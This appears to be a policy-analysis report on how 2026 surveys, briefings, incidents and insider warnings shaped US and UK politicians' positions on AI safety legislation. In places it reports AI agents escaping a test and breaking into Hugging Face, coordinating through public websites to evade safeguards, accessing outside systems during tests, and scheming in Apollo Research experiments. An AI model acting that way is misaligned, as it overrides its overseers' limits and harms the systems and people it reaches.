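Politicians have a reason to follow public opinion on AI when they expect to lose votes by ignoring it. Before the November 2026 midterm elections, AI and data centers became important issues in the races for governor of Ohio and for Senate seats in Ohio and Michigan. Some Republican candidates distanced themselves from the Trump administration's approach, according to iDNES.cz's *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*. Data centers are a concrete local issue, and 49 percent of Americans in the Annenberg survey opposed building them in their area. Blocking them might slow American AI companies, but it would not restrict foreign rivals.

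The larger obstacle is that few people choose candidates based on AI. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay from May 2026, points out that AI was not yet among Americans' 20 most important issues, although in January its importance was rising faster than that of any other issue. A backlash, as the essay uses the term, requires demands for specific policies, and negative feeling can last a long time without producing any. A senator who ignores the 64 percent who think AI is moving too fast may lose few votes if most of them vote on prices or immigration instead.

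Voters who agree on caution disagree about who should oversee AI, so each institution can leave the job to another. In the Fox News poll, 28 percent chose the technology industry, 26 percent state governments, 24 percent Congress and 11 percent the president.

AI has divided Americans along party lines less than most issues have. In the Annenberg survey, 77 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. When asked to compare Kamala Harris with Donald Trump, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said she would have handled AI regulation better. That 65-point gap was the smallest among the eight issues tested, and the gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) likewise observe that AI has not become strongly polarizing in advanced democracies.

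That could change if party leaders take opposite sides. Trump has called warnings about AI a hoax. By October, about three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with about half of Republicans. Forty percent of Democrats saw a high risk of extinction, compared with 24 percent of Republicans. Once voters associate an issue with a party, new information may push them toward that party's usual position. In an experiment on unemployment insurance, *Does Job Insecurity Shape Policy Preferences?*, Republicans preferred less generous benefits after reading any forecast about the economy, whether it made the future look more or less secure. Democrats and independents barely reacted. Evidence of danger from AI could divide voters in the same way, but about four in ten Americans trust neither party on the issue, so both parties could still change their positions.

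American opinion could also affect Chinese decisions. Chinese officials can read American polls, and public support for a slowdown is some evidence that the United States might keep to an agreement. That evidence is weak as long as the president opposes a slowdown and voters seldom punish politicians over AI. Chinese leaders would probably give more weight to what the US government does.

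## What policymakers believe and what briefings do

Surveys of officials are rarer than surveys of voters, and usually smaller. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more detailed ones, by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank concerned with security risks from new technology. In the survey, 111 American practitioners in defense, diplomacy, intelligence and technology policy answered more than 70 questions. Eighty-seven percent serve or have served in the US government, including former under secretaries and retired generals. Among those with government experience, 47 percent had worked at the Department of Defense and 17 percent in Congress, so the results are a better guide to the executive branch than to the legislature.

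### What national security practitioners expect

The median practitioner surveyed expected AI with human-level knowledge and intelligence in every domain by 2032. The median date for AI that significantly surpasses humans in every domain was 2038, although 20 respondents thought this would never happen. The public expects much slower progress. Its median forecast for AI that can reliably do a day's worth of programming was 2037, five years after the practitioners' median date for human-level AI in every domain.

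Specialists also rated current systems highly. Of the 42 respondents who answered the cybersecurity questions, 92 percent said AI agents could already find software vulnerabilities on their own, and 82 percent said agents matched human experts on specific tasks. Another group of 25, mostly specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, answered questions about biological threats. A third said AI was already making it meaningfully easier to develop biological weapons, and 37 percent expected it to do so within two or three years.

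Many respondents thought their colleagues' understanding of AI was out of date. "We are fighting the war of 2023 still," one wrote. Others thought leaders overestimated what current AI can do and underestimated how hard it is to build into military equipment. Respondents often complained that the government cannot test AI systems independently and so has to rely on what companies tell it.

### Losing control or falling behind

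IST asked respondents how likely AI was to operate outside human control within ten years. The median answer was 33 percent, and the middle half of answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Yet only 26 percent of respondents saw at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10 million people before 2050, and most put the risk of extinction within 50 years below 1 percent.

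Many respondents must therefore think that AI could escape control without causing a catastrophe. Some may have counted small incidents, since an agent that briefly breaks out of a test is literally outside human control. The 33 percent figure is a poor measure of how many officials fear disaster, and it is easy to overstate. *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) quotes the survey's lead author telling the launch event that respondents were "very confident" AI would operate outside human control within ten years, which a median of 33 percent does not support.

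IST also asked how large a risk of catastrophe society should tolerate to lead in AI and gain the wealth and strategic power that would bring. States face a similar choice in the race models. Thirty-five percent of respondents said less than 1 percent, 12 percent would accept a risk of 20 percent or more, and 24 percent were too uncertain to name a limit. People who might advise the same president thus differ by a factor of at least 20 in the risk they would accept, so they could disagree about what to do even if they agreed on the size of the danger.

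The survey's most prominent finding compares each person's estimate of the risk with the limit that person would accept. Sixty-one percent put the risk at or above their limit, but only 56 people answered both questions. The percentages imply these numbers:

| Estimated risk of catastrophe | People | Share of the 56 | Share of all 111 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a higher range than their limit | 25 | 45% | 23% |
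| In the same range as their limit | 9 | 16% | 8% |
| In a lower range than their limit | 22 | 39% | 20% |
| No answer to one or both questions | 55 | | 50% |

The report's foreword attributes this view to a majority of respondents, but 34 of the 111 held it. Nine of those 34 chose the same range for both answers, so their estimates could be slightly above or below their limits.

Respondents were divided on how to balance speed and safety, with 38 percent choosing a balanced approach, 32 percent leaning toward safety and 29 percent toward speed. These options do not distinguish between slowing down alone and slowing down together with China, the distinction that matters most in a trust game. Respondents were clearer about the kind of AI they wanted. Only 10 percent would prioritize systems that are both general-purpose and highly autonomous, the kind the leading companies are building.

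They supported agreements with other countries but doubted whether these would work. Fifty-four percent thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China, and 7 percent thought it would lower it. Sixty-one percent wanted the United States to pursue arms control for AI-enabled weapons, and 10 percent were opposed. But when they rated ways to reduce catastrophic risk from AI, international coordination came last, with 44 percent considering it effective. (Testing came first, at 79 percent in one part of the report and 74 percent in another.) Players in a trust game who want mutual restraint but do not expect it would answer this way, but so would people who think coordination achieves little even when everyone takes part.

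The sample probably makes officials look more concerned about AI than they are. IST invited 350 people, found through its own contacts and other participants' suggestions, and about two thirds did not complete the survey. Of those who did, 93 percent had already worked on AI policy, risk or strategy. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, supported the project, and its head of AI and national security contributed to it and spoke at the launch. IST states that the authors alone are responsible for the analysis.

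These biases cast more doubt on absolute figures, such as the median date of 2032, than on the contrast between support for arms control and doubts about coordination, because both come from the same respondents. The timing matters too. According to Mauro, the survey opened on April 30, just after Anthropic announced its Mythos model, and closed on July 15, just before the Hugging Face break-in became known.

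### Local officials before and after ChatGPT

An earlier survey shows how quickly officials' views can change. In *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) asked the same questions of 524 elected officials in spring 2022 and 504 in spring 2023, before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. A nonprofit drew the officials at random from counties, towns and cities with more than 1,000 residents, so the sample is more representative than IST's.

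| Share of local officials | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Government should regulate AI, all officials | 56% | 74% |
| Government should regulate AI, Democrats | 75% | 84% |
| Government should regulate AI, Republicans | 43% | 68% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be positive | 37% | 22% |
| AI's overall effect up to 2100 will be negative | 35% | 55% |

An increase of 18 percentage points in support for regulation is far more than chance would produce in samples of this size. A change in party mix does not explain it either, because the 2023 sample had slightly more Republicans, who are less favorable to regulation. The release of ChatGPT is the obvious explanation, though Hatz and colleagues say they cannot rule out other events in the same year. The two samples contained different people, so the survey cannot show which officials changed their minds.

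The difference between the parties shrank from 32 points to 16, but Democrats remained more supportive of most specific policies, including stronger antitrust rules and safety requirements for AI systems. The two parties had similar expectations about most of AI's effects, so similar expectations were not enough to produce agreement on policy, even among officials of the same country.

Although officials held these opinions, just over half said over the two years that they were not adequately informed to make decisions about AI. Fifty-seven percent thought their local government was unlikely to face such decisions in the next few years. Officials were least certain about international effects. Fifty-six percent thought AI would make war between great powers more likely, but about a quarter said they did not know.

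The episode is dated, since officials in 2023 were reacting to a chatbot. Few of them had any say over national policy. Still, a product people could try for themselves coincided with a large shift within a year, whereas the forecasts in Menon and Zhang's experiment did not measurably change the public's policy views.

### Members of Congress who want to race

A legislator can take advanced AI very seriously and conclude that the country must build it faster. An informal review of public statements by every member of Congress found about 20 who seemed to expect AI with abilities at or near human level. About a third of them spoke mainly or only about beating China. One was Representative Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, who wondered whether humankind would have been better off never discovering AI, but said it was too late to go back and the world was now in a race to win it.

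That position makes sense for a player in a trust game who believes the other side is already racing. In both parties, most members who mentioned AI also brought up China, although the most conservative were more likely to treat China as the only issue.

The review's method is weak. One AI model searched the web for each member's statements, and another scored how seriously the member took advanced AI, its dangers and competition with China. The author checked the quotations in the write-up but only some of the scores, and called the scores noisy. The search found nothing substantial for 151 members. Politicians' public statements may also differ from their beliefs.

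The labels can also mislead. The review classed Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, as mostly concerned about losing to China. But Tkeshelashvili and colleagues note that in March 2026 she introduced a bill to restrict the military's use of AI for lethal force, nuclear weapons and spying on Americans. A politician can want to stay ahead of China and still favor limits, so the review is better evidence that some policymakers hold the racing position than of how many do.

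### Who informs legislators

Congress has had little technical advice of its own since 1995, when it closed the Office of Technology Assessment, its in-house research body on new technology. Legislators now depend on companies, campaigners, academics and whatever their staff can find. In *What Congress Actually Needs to Do About AI*, Moran (2026) argues for rebuilding Congress's own expertise.

Policymakers also increasingly get information from AI. Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reports on a survey of 2,060 federal policymakers and senior staff by the research firm Penta Group. In the survey, 27 percent said AI informs their view of a topic, up from 17 percent in 2025, and six in ten use it every day. Republicans are more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69 percent versus 57 percent) and less likely to avoid it altogether (5 percent versus 13 percent).

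Using AI regularly should give policymakers a better sense of what public models can do, but they mostly use it for background research, writing and brainstorming. Those tasks reveal little about whether an AI agent could break into a network or evade its developer. Policymakers who ask a model about AI regulation are also consulting a product made by a company they might regulate.

### Briefing British parliamentarians

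Briefings are a more direct way to change what legislators know. ControlAI, a British campaign group, has held them on an unusual scale. García Martínez, in *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, describes its meetings with more than 70 parliamentarians between late 2024 and May 2025. Just over a third sat in the House of Commons, about as many in the House of Lords, and the rest in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

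Most knew little about AI. García Martínez estimates that 80 to 85 percent were only somewhat familiar with it, usually from occasionally using ChatGPT for simple tasks. One staff member said it was "only good for chicken recipes, and not even very good ones!" Members of Parliament typically have three to five staff, many of whom work mainly on constituents' problems, so hardly anyone had time to study AI. Several said that technology companies often lobbied them about its benefits and that they rarely heard about the risks.

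The briefings lasted 45 minutes. The briefers began with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be a global priority, rather than asserting the risk themselves. They also showed who had signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. García Martínez found that legislators were more persuaded by a warning from the people building the technology than by one from an unknown campaigner.

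The briefers could then explain why those people were worried. Developers train AI systems on large amounts of data instead of writing their behavior line by line, so they understand only part of how the systems work. Companies are also building agents that act with little supervision. As evidence, the briefers cited experiments by Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. In those experiments, models schemed to pursue goals their developers had not intended. The briefers compared AI with bridges, medicines and aircraft, which must meet safety standards before the public uses them. They also brought press articles and a poll in which 87 percent of the British public wanted developers to prove that their systems were safe before release.

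Some legislators suspected that company leaders were exaggerating the danger to attract investment. The briefers replied that academic scientists had given the same warnings, and that some employees had been willing to give up millions of dollars in shares to speak out. One parliamentarian trusted company boards to stop any project that became too dangerous. Others doubted that a government unable to remove harmful videos from the internet could manage advanced AI.

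One in three of the legislators then publicly backed ControlAI's campaign, acknowledging concern that AI poses an extinction risk and calling for targeted regulation of the most advanced systems. People had told ControlAI at the outset that no legislator would support such strong wording.

That result is notable, but it does not show how much the briefings changed anyone's mind. ControlAI had no comparison group, and the legislators who accepted an invitation may already have been more worried. García Martínez followed up persistently with those who did not reply and asked those who came to suggest interested colleagues, which would also have brought in sympathetic people. The British technology secretary had publicly warned in early 2025 that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic, so ControlAI was not the only influence. Backing a campaign is also easier than voting for a law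 that a party's leaders oppose.

A fairer test is possible even with so few people. ControlAI could brief a randomly chosen half of the interested legislators, ask both halves to back the statement, and then brief the rest. With 35 people in each half, a difference as large as 33 percent versus 10 percent would more likely than not be statistically significant. A quiz some months later could show what the legislators remembered.

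García Martínez describes the aim as building common knowledge. Private briefings cannot do that alone, but a public statement helps, because legislators can see which colleagues have signed and so risk less by signing too. ControlAI's list could help a British majority form, but American and Chinese leaders would learn very little about each other from it.

The British setting may also have made caution easier. The briefings covered a danger to everyone and rules for developers, and Britain is not one of the two countries most often described as racing for superintelligence. An American legislator who hears the same evidence is more likely to ask what China would do. Hindustan Times' *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat* reports that some American legislators have now heard similar warnings, after an Anthropic researcher's resignation letter spread widely in September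 2026.

### Are policymakers learning the wrong thing?

Some critics think that briefings about superintelligence leave policymakers worse informed. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, argues that talk of AGI serves the companies that promise to build it, because they rely on that promise to attract investment. Salvaggio also argues that politicians facing hard problems are tempted to believe these companies, and then neglect narrower goals that AI could help with now. Salvaggio cites a survey of 475 AI researchers, 76 percent of whom thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

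This has proved a poor forecast. The survey question concerned scaling up the methods of the time, but developers have since gained a great deal from reinforcement learning, and their models often complete programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day. Companies have a motive to exaggerate, but that is not evidence that they are wrong. In Todd's review of recent forecasts, their leaders were more accurate than the superforecasters.

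Salvaggio's complaint about definitions has held up better. Dario Amodei has described AGI as smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, while Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft has proposed defining it as a system that can turn $100,000 into $1 million. Two governments could both announce that AGI was near and mean different things. Some of IST's respondents raised the same problem and argued that policy should not depend on whether or when AGI arrives. Salvaggio recommends demanding specifics. For example, a legislator could ask whether a model can break into a power company's network unaided, and both supporters and critics of the AGI idea could accept the answer.

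Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) raised a different objection in *AI as Normal Technology*. They accepted that AI is powerful but denied that its capabilities determine its effects. They compared AI to electricity and the internet, and expected its transformative effects to take decades because people and organizations adopt new tools slowly. They argued that if this is right, drastic measures designed to control superintelligence would make things much worse. They preferred policies that reduce uncertainty and make society more resilient to accidents and misuse.

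By November 2026 the argument gave more weight to rapid progress. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They still hold that human and organizational change will set the pace. AI may speed up drug discovery, for instance, but clinical trials take years. They think many AI executives and some of the industry's fiercest critics wrongly assume that superintelligence would remove such obstacles.

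Kapoor and colleagues also see a growing gap between tasks whose results are easy to check and open-ended ones. When they had leading AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. Recent successes in mathematics are consistent with this gap, because proofs can be checked. Claude Fable 5.2's 41 percent on the Remote Labor Index is harder to reconcile with their view, because clients' projects are less tidy than benchmark tasks. But the model still fell short on most of the projects, and a paid project with a written brief is more clearly defined than original research. The rejected papers show what AI agents could do in 2026, and better models may not have the same limits.

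If Kapoor and colleagues are right about the pace of change, a lead in AI matters less than many politicians think, because a government would need years to turn a better model into military or economic power. IST's respondents gave this view some support. They named poor data systems, slow procurement and too few trained staff as the main obstacles to military AI, and one suggested that the military that learned fastest would beat one with slightly better AI.

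A government that accepted this argument might find restraint easier, even if it became less afraid of catastrophe. In the simplified race model with two equal states, a government began to race when it doubled its estimates of both the harm from catastrophe and the winner's advantage. If it then believed that slow adoption would halve both, it would again hold back as long as its rival did. A briefing that made officials less impressed by AI could therefore do more for coordination than one that impressed and frightened them equally.

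Slow adoption gives less protection against loss of control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were in a developer's own test, so the break-in did not depend on hospitals, armies or regulators adopting them. Kapoor and colleagues propose resilience against such dangers, and a country can strengthen its networks and hospitals without waiting for a rival to agree. But better defenses at home would not stop another country from building a system that nobody could control, and it is unclear how well they would protect against such a system.

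## Whether the incidents and warnings of 2026 changed politicians' positions

In the second half of 2026, American politicians saw stronger evidence of AI's dangers than they had seen in any briefing. AI agents had escaped a test and attacked another company, and people who build AI were saying in public that it might kill everyone. Many politicians changed how they talked about AI, and some wrote bills. By early December, Congress had passed none of them, and President Trump still opposed binding rules.

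### From the break-in to the midterms

Congress was already discussing AI rules before the break-in but had little hope of passing any. In early June, Trump signed an order suggesting that developers give the government 30 days to review their latest models before release. The next day, Sam Altman of OpenAI was on Capitol Hill promoting federal rules that included mandatory review, according to Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal*. When asked whether Congress could pass something in 2026, Senator Maria Cantwell, the top Democrat on the Commerce Committee, answered, "It's June." Many Democrats preferred to wait until after the November midterms, when they might control the result.

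In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* describes two bipartisan bills that House members introduced on July 23. The Frontier Act, by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require audits of large developers. The AI Kill Switch Act, by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. The break-in does not fully explain the Frontier Act, because Obernolte and Trahan were already about to release a draft in June.

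On September 8, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic after four months and given up his shares, wrote on X that AI developers sincerely thought their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade." Evan Hubinger, who still worked at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans!" Three days later, *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) reported that dozens of members of Congress, most of them Democrats, had called for urgent action. The proposals included a special session of Congress, a new committee and a new federal agency.

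The company leaders then called for a slower pace on September 12. Two days later, Trump dismissed their call and described the claim that AI would take over and destroy the world as a "hoax".

Two senators then tried to pass bills by unanimous consent, which skips a recorded vote but fails if any senator objects. On September 16 John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, offered a bill requiring a "kill switch" in advanced models, and Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected. On September 29 Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, offered a bill to create an AI Safety Board, and Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. Trump signed his voluntary accord with six AI companies the same day.

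In November Democrats won both chambers of Congress for the term that starts in January 2027. By early December, members had proposed stronger bills than any before the election, but the president who would have to sign them had not changed his position.

### Six politicians before and after

To see whether the warnings changed anyone's mind, we can compare what six prominent politicians said and did before and after Coxon's post.

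| | Before September 8 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ted Cruz | Wanted to override state AI laws and put competition with China ahead of regulation | Called the danger "scary stuff" (September 9); objected to Warner's bill (September 29) |
| John Thune, Republican, Senate majority leader | Introduced an AI accountability bill with Klobuchar (November 2023); said he was working on legislation (late July 2026) | Called for guardrails that would not cost the US its lead (September 14) |
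| Amy Klobuchar, Minnesota Democrat | Introduced the 2023 bill with Thune | "It's clear we need to act now and not wait" (September) |
| Josh Hawley, Missouri Republican | Introduced a bill for federal evaluation of advanced AI (September 2025) | Began investigating OpenAI (September 9); called for mandatory testing before release (September 29) |
| Bernie Sanders, Vermont independent | Announced a bill to ban superintelligence (September 3) | Introduced the ban (September) |
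| Donald Trump | Revoked Biden's AI order (January 2025); ordered voluntary reviews of new models (June 2026) | Called the danger a "hoax" (September 14); signed a voluntary accord (September 29) |

Cruz's language changed the most. In November he hoped both parties would find "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. But his conditions stayed the same. When he objected to Warner's bill, he said federal standards must deal with the "burgeoning patchwork of state laws" and described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) notes that he had stressed both points for two years.

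The warnings seem to have changed Thune's and Klobuchar's sense of urgency more than their goals. According to Reuters, Thune was already describing the legislation in late July as something he had worked on "for quite a while". According to AP's *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation but Trump, Congress are not rushing* (2026), he spoke to Klobuchar about a "path forward" on the night of the company leaders' call.

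Hawley and Sanders had taken strong positions before Coxon spoke. Hawley's 2025 bill, written with the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, would have required developers to put advanced systems through a federal evaluation program. Sanders announced his ban five days before Coxon's post, so the post cannot have prompted it, though the break-in may have.

Trump's position is harder to determine because his statements and his administration's actions conflict. On September 13 he said that he was not "downplaying" the risks but that AI would be "more good than bad", according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. By the next day he was calling the danger a hoax. He promised to look for "BAD" uses of AI with the "already existing Criminal and Civil Justice System" (MeriTalk's *Trump Stands Up Super Intelligence Force*). He called the voluntary accord he signed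 later that month "morally binding", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) contrasts the accord with the June order, which gave the government a role in reviewing models.

His officials went somewhat further. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the task force Trump created on October 4, and said that month that it was considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents. "If your product does that, you are responsible," he said of systems that hack websites, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force later gave developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), which also describes a bill requiring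 government approval before release as formalizing the administration's current approach. If that is right, the government was already exercising more control than Trump's public statements suggest, but a president can drop an informal requirement at any time.

Positions changed little in the six cases. The broader change was among members of Congress who had said less about AI. Reuters noted that the September reaction drew in lawmakers who do not often engage forcefully in AI debates. Patty Murray, the top Democrat on the Senate committee that allocates federal spending, joined the calls for new rules, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, wrote that "Washington needs to wake up and take this seriously."

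### From words to bills

A bill is a better sign that a politician has changed position than a post on X, which is easy to write and commits them to nothing. A bill's sponsors have to decide who would test AI systems and what would happen if a system failed the tests. The main safety bills differ a great deal on both points.

| Bill and main sponsors | What it would do | Position in early December |
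|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (Lieu, Moran) | Require a means of shutdown, which the homeland security secretary could order in some catastrophes | Introduced in July |
| Frontier Act (Trahan; originally also Obernolte) | Require independent audits and let the commerce secretary halt development in an emergency | Introduced in July; Trahan has revised it without Obernolte's formal support |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (Sanders, Casar) | Ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a federal safety agency exists | Introduced in September |
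| AI Emergency Button Act (Kennedy) | Require a kill switch that the company controls | Paul objected on September 16 |
| AI Safety Board bill (Warner) | Set enforceable standards and give the board access to models 45 days before release | Cruz objected on September 29 |
| MONITOR Act (Schiff) | Require approval before release | Introduced around the start of December |
| SAFE AI Act (Beyer, Jacobs, Maloy) | Put government evaluators inside companies and allow limits on the growth of capabilities | Discussion draft |

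The bills became more demanding over these months. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is the first to deal directly with the pace of AI development, and it would in effect let the government forbid fully automated AI research. It also has a Republican sponsor, Celeste Maloy of Utah. Most of its measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, so if Trump signed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, though the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately.

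None of this shows how many members would vote for a safety law. A single objection blocked each of the Senate's two attempts by unanimous consent, so nobody else had to take a recorded position. Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, told AP in September that several bills had enough support to pass and that the problem was leadership. He may be right, but his claim is untested because party leaders control which bills reach the floor. A politician can also sponsor a strict bill partly because it is unlikely to pass.

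### What did the persuading

The break-in had been public for more than a month when Coxon resigned, so it cannot by itself explain why so many members spoke up that week. Insider warnings alone cannot explain it either, because employees of OpenAI and Anthropic had voiced safety concerns before, and Reuters found the September reaction broader than the reactions to those earlier warnings. An insider's warning may carry more weight after a concrete incident, and may also make the incident seem more alarming by explaining what it could lead to.

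The evidence had also grown since July. Blumenthal wrote to OpenAI that week about reports that its agents had made wider attempts to evade safeguards, including by coordinating through public websites. Other developers' models had also accessed outside systems during tests. Some members may have been reacting to this growing evidence, and Coxon's post may only have given them an occasion to speak.

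Coxon was persuasive for reasons the British briefings had already suggested. He worked in the industry and gave up money to speak. He described what developers themselves believed, and Hubinger and another current employee confirmed his claim within days, so it was hard to dismiss as one unhappy man's complaint. Sam Silverman, a policy and communications adviser quoted by Hindustan Times, said it was the first time most politicians had heard from a researcher. That is probably an exaggeration, because many researchers had testified, briefed legislators or signed public statements since 2023.

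His bluntness also put some people off. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously, "I think he's wrong," and said that people who made such extreme predictions usually undermined their own credibility. The member still supported a select committee on AI, partly because it would save their staff from having to learn the subject.

The company leaders' agreement came too late to cause the first reactions, because members had been calling for action for four days before Amodei published his essay. The agreement may have mattered more to Thune, who contacted Klobuchar the same night, and to members who worried that safety rules would hurt American companies. But the leaders' statements may have hardened Trump's opposition. AI-related stocks fell worldwide on September 14, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), and Trump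 sees the industry as driving the stock market.

The election was eight weeks away, and Democrats clearly stood to gain from an issue that Republican leaders were declining to act on. Many said they would deal with AI in 2027 if they won. Former President Obama told Democrats to develop a clear message on it. Average public opinion about AI had hardly moved since March, so politicians were not responding to a sudden change among voters. They more likely realized from the September warnings that they could use a concern voters already had.

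The results seem to partly support that calculation. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports an exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) interpret such findings as a mandate to address AI policy. But the question combined AI with data centers, so some of these voters may have been angry about electricity bills without wanting limits on superintelligence. Voters also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centers.

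Elections can change a legislature's position even if no member changes their mind. The new members include Scott Wiener, who wrote several AI laws as a California legislator, and Abdul El-Sayed of Michigan, who campaigned for a pause on frontier research. Their arrival may do more for AI legislation than any change in the views of members who were already serving in September.

### What research on focusing events predicts

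In *After Disaster* (1997), a study of how disasters affect legislation, the political scientist Thomas Birkland defines a focusing event as a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm, or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn about at almost the same time. The Hugging Face break-in only partly fits this definition. It was sudden and suggested that worse could follow, but it caused little visible harm, and the details came out over weeks.

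The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill is a clearer case. In March 1989 the tanker spilled about 11 million gallons of oil off Alaska. Congress had argued for some 14 years about who should pay for spills, and it passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after this one. The same interval after the break-in would end in December 2027, though one case is not much of a basis for a forecast. Legislation was also easier to pass after the spill because television had shown its victims and legislators had spent years working through the remedies. By contrast, Thune and Klobuchar's bill goes back only to 2023, and most of its rivals date from 2026.

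John Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) explains why many alarming events lead to no law. In Kingdon's account, a policy window opens when officials recognize a problem while a workable proposal is ready and the politics are favorable. In September 2026 many members of Congress recognized the problem, but they had not agreed on a proposal and the president opposed them. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, wrote that week that the AI policy window was "open, for now."

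Kingdon's work suggests that attention fades without new events, but in 2026 the events continued. According to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet*, in late September OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accessed the websites of three federal agencies, and it canceled the release of a model that had failed its safety tests. In October the public learned that Anthropic's agents had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications to the State Department during testing. These events probably help explain why members were still writing safety bills in December.

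Warner told AP, "We never do anything until we have a holy heck moment." AP compared the AI debate with the 2008 financial crisis and the COVID-19 pandemic, when a Republican president and congressional Democrats acted together quickly. In both cases, millions of people had already been harmed and the president wanted a law. If fast action requires those conditions, evidence that AI could cause a catastrophe may not be enough to prompt it until AI has already caused a smaller one.

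### Fear of losing to China

Opponents of new rules cited the race with China more than doubts about the evidence. Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, said on September 13 that if Congress rushed into an emergency session to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". Trump repeated his slogan about winning AI when he spoke to reporters that weekend. Representative Westerman had shown that a politician can fear AI and still hold this view, so more evidence of danger would not necessarily change opponents' minds.

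The argument is stronger against a unilateral pause than against the bills that reached the Senate floor. Warner's bill would give the safety board access to models at least 45 days before release. Delaying every release by the full 45 days would use up 30 to 50 percent of the three-to-five-month lead Representative McCaul had given. But a company could keep developing its next model during that time, and might give the board access while it finished its own tests, so the effect on the underlying lead would be much smaller.

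Thune tried to satisfy both sides by saying that Congress could put guardrails around the more consequential threats without harming America's ability to stay ahead. This position could plausibly win Republican votes, but it limits the law to measures that barely slow American companies. Anyone proposing restrictions that would slow them substantially would have to address what China would do. Senator Chris Van Hollen, a Maryland Democrat, offered an answer in September when he called for urgent talks with China on safety and testing.

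Concern about China makes it easier to pass laws restricting chip exports. In November, after a scandal over the Nvidia chief executive's relationship with a suspected Chinese intelligence asset, members of both parties pushed to add such restrictions to the annual defense bill. Lau and colleagues report that Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, both supported the idea. The restrictions would slow China without imposing safety requirements on American developers.

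### Suspicion of companies that ask for rules

Legislators on both the right and the left distrusted the AI companies' support for regulation, but drew opposite conclusions. On September 14 Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy." He took their willingness to risk this as a sign of a conspiracy, though it could also be read as a sign of sincerity. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, told the companies to regulate themselves and to "stop pretending you need anyone else's permission."

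Hindustan Times reported that Sacks and Cruz also shared posts questioning whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that warn about AI and donate to liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. The nonprofits have some ties to Anthropic staff, which critics can cite, but coordination would not make the warning false.

Political funding from the AI industry adds to the suspicion. The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* describes two rival political groups. Leading the Future has funding from Greg Brockman of OpenAI and several technology investors. Public First Action, which supports AI safeguards, received $40 million from Anthropic in 2026. Opponents can therefore present Anthropic's calls for regulation as an attempt to use politics against its competitors.

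Democrats and consumer groups worried that companies would write weak rules for themselves. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii asked whether companies approaching the biggest stock market launches in history would voluntarily put safety ahead of profit. In a letter published on September 16, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and other organizations asked the Senate to let the government, not companies, set binding standards and to make independent audits mandatory (ARI, 2026).

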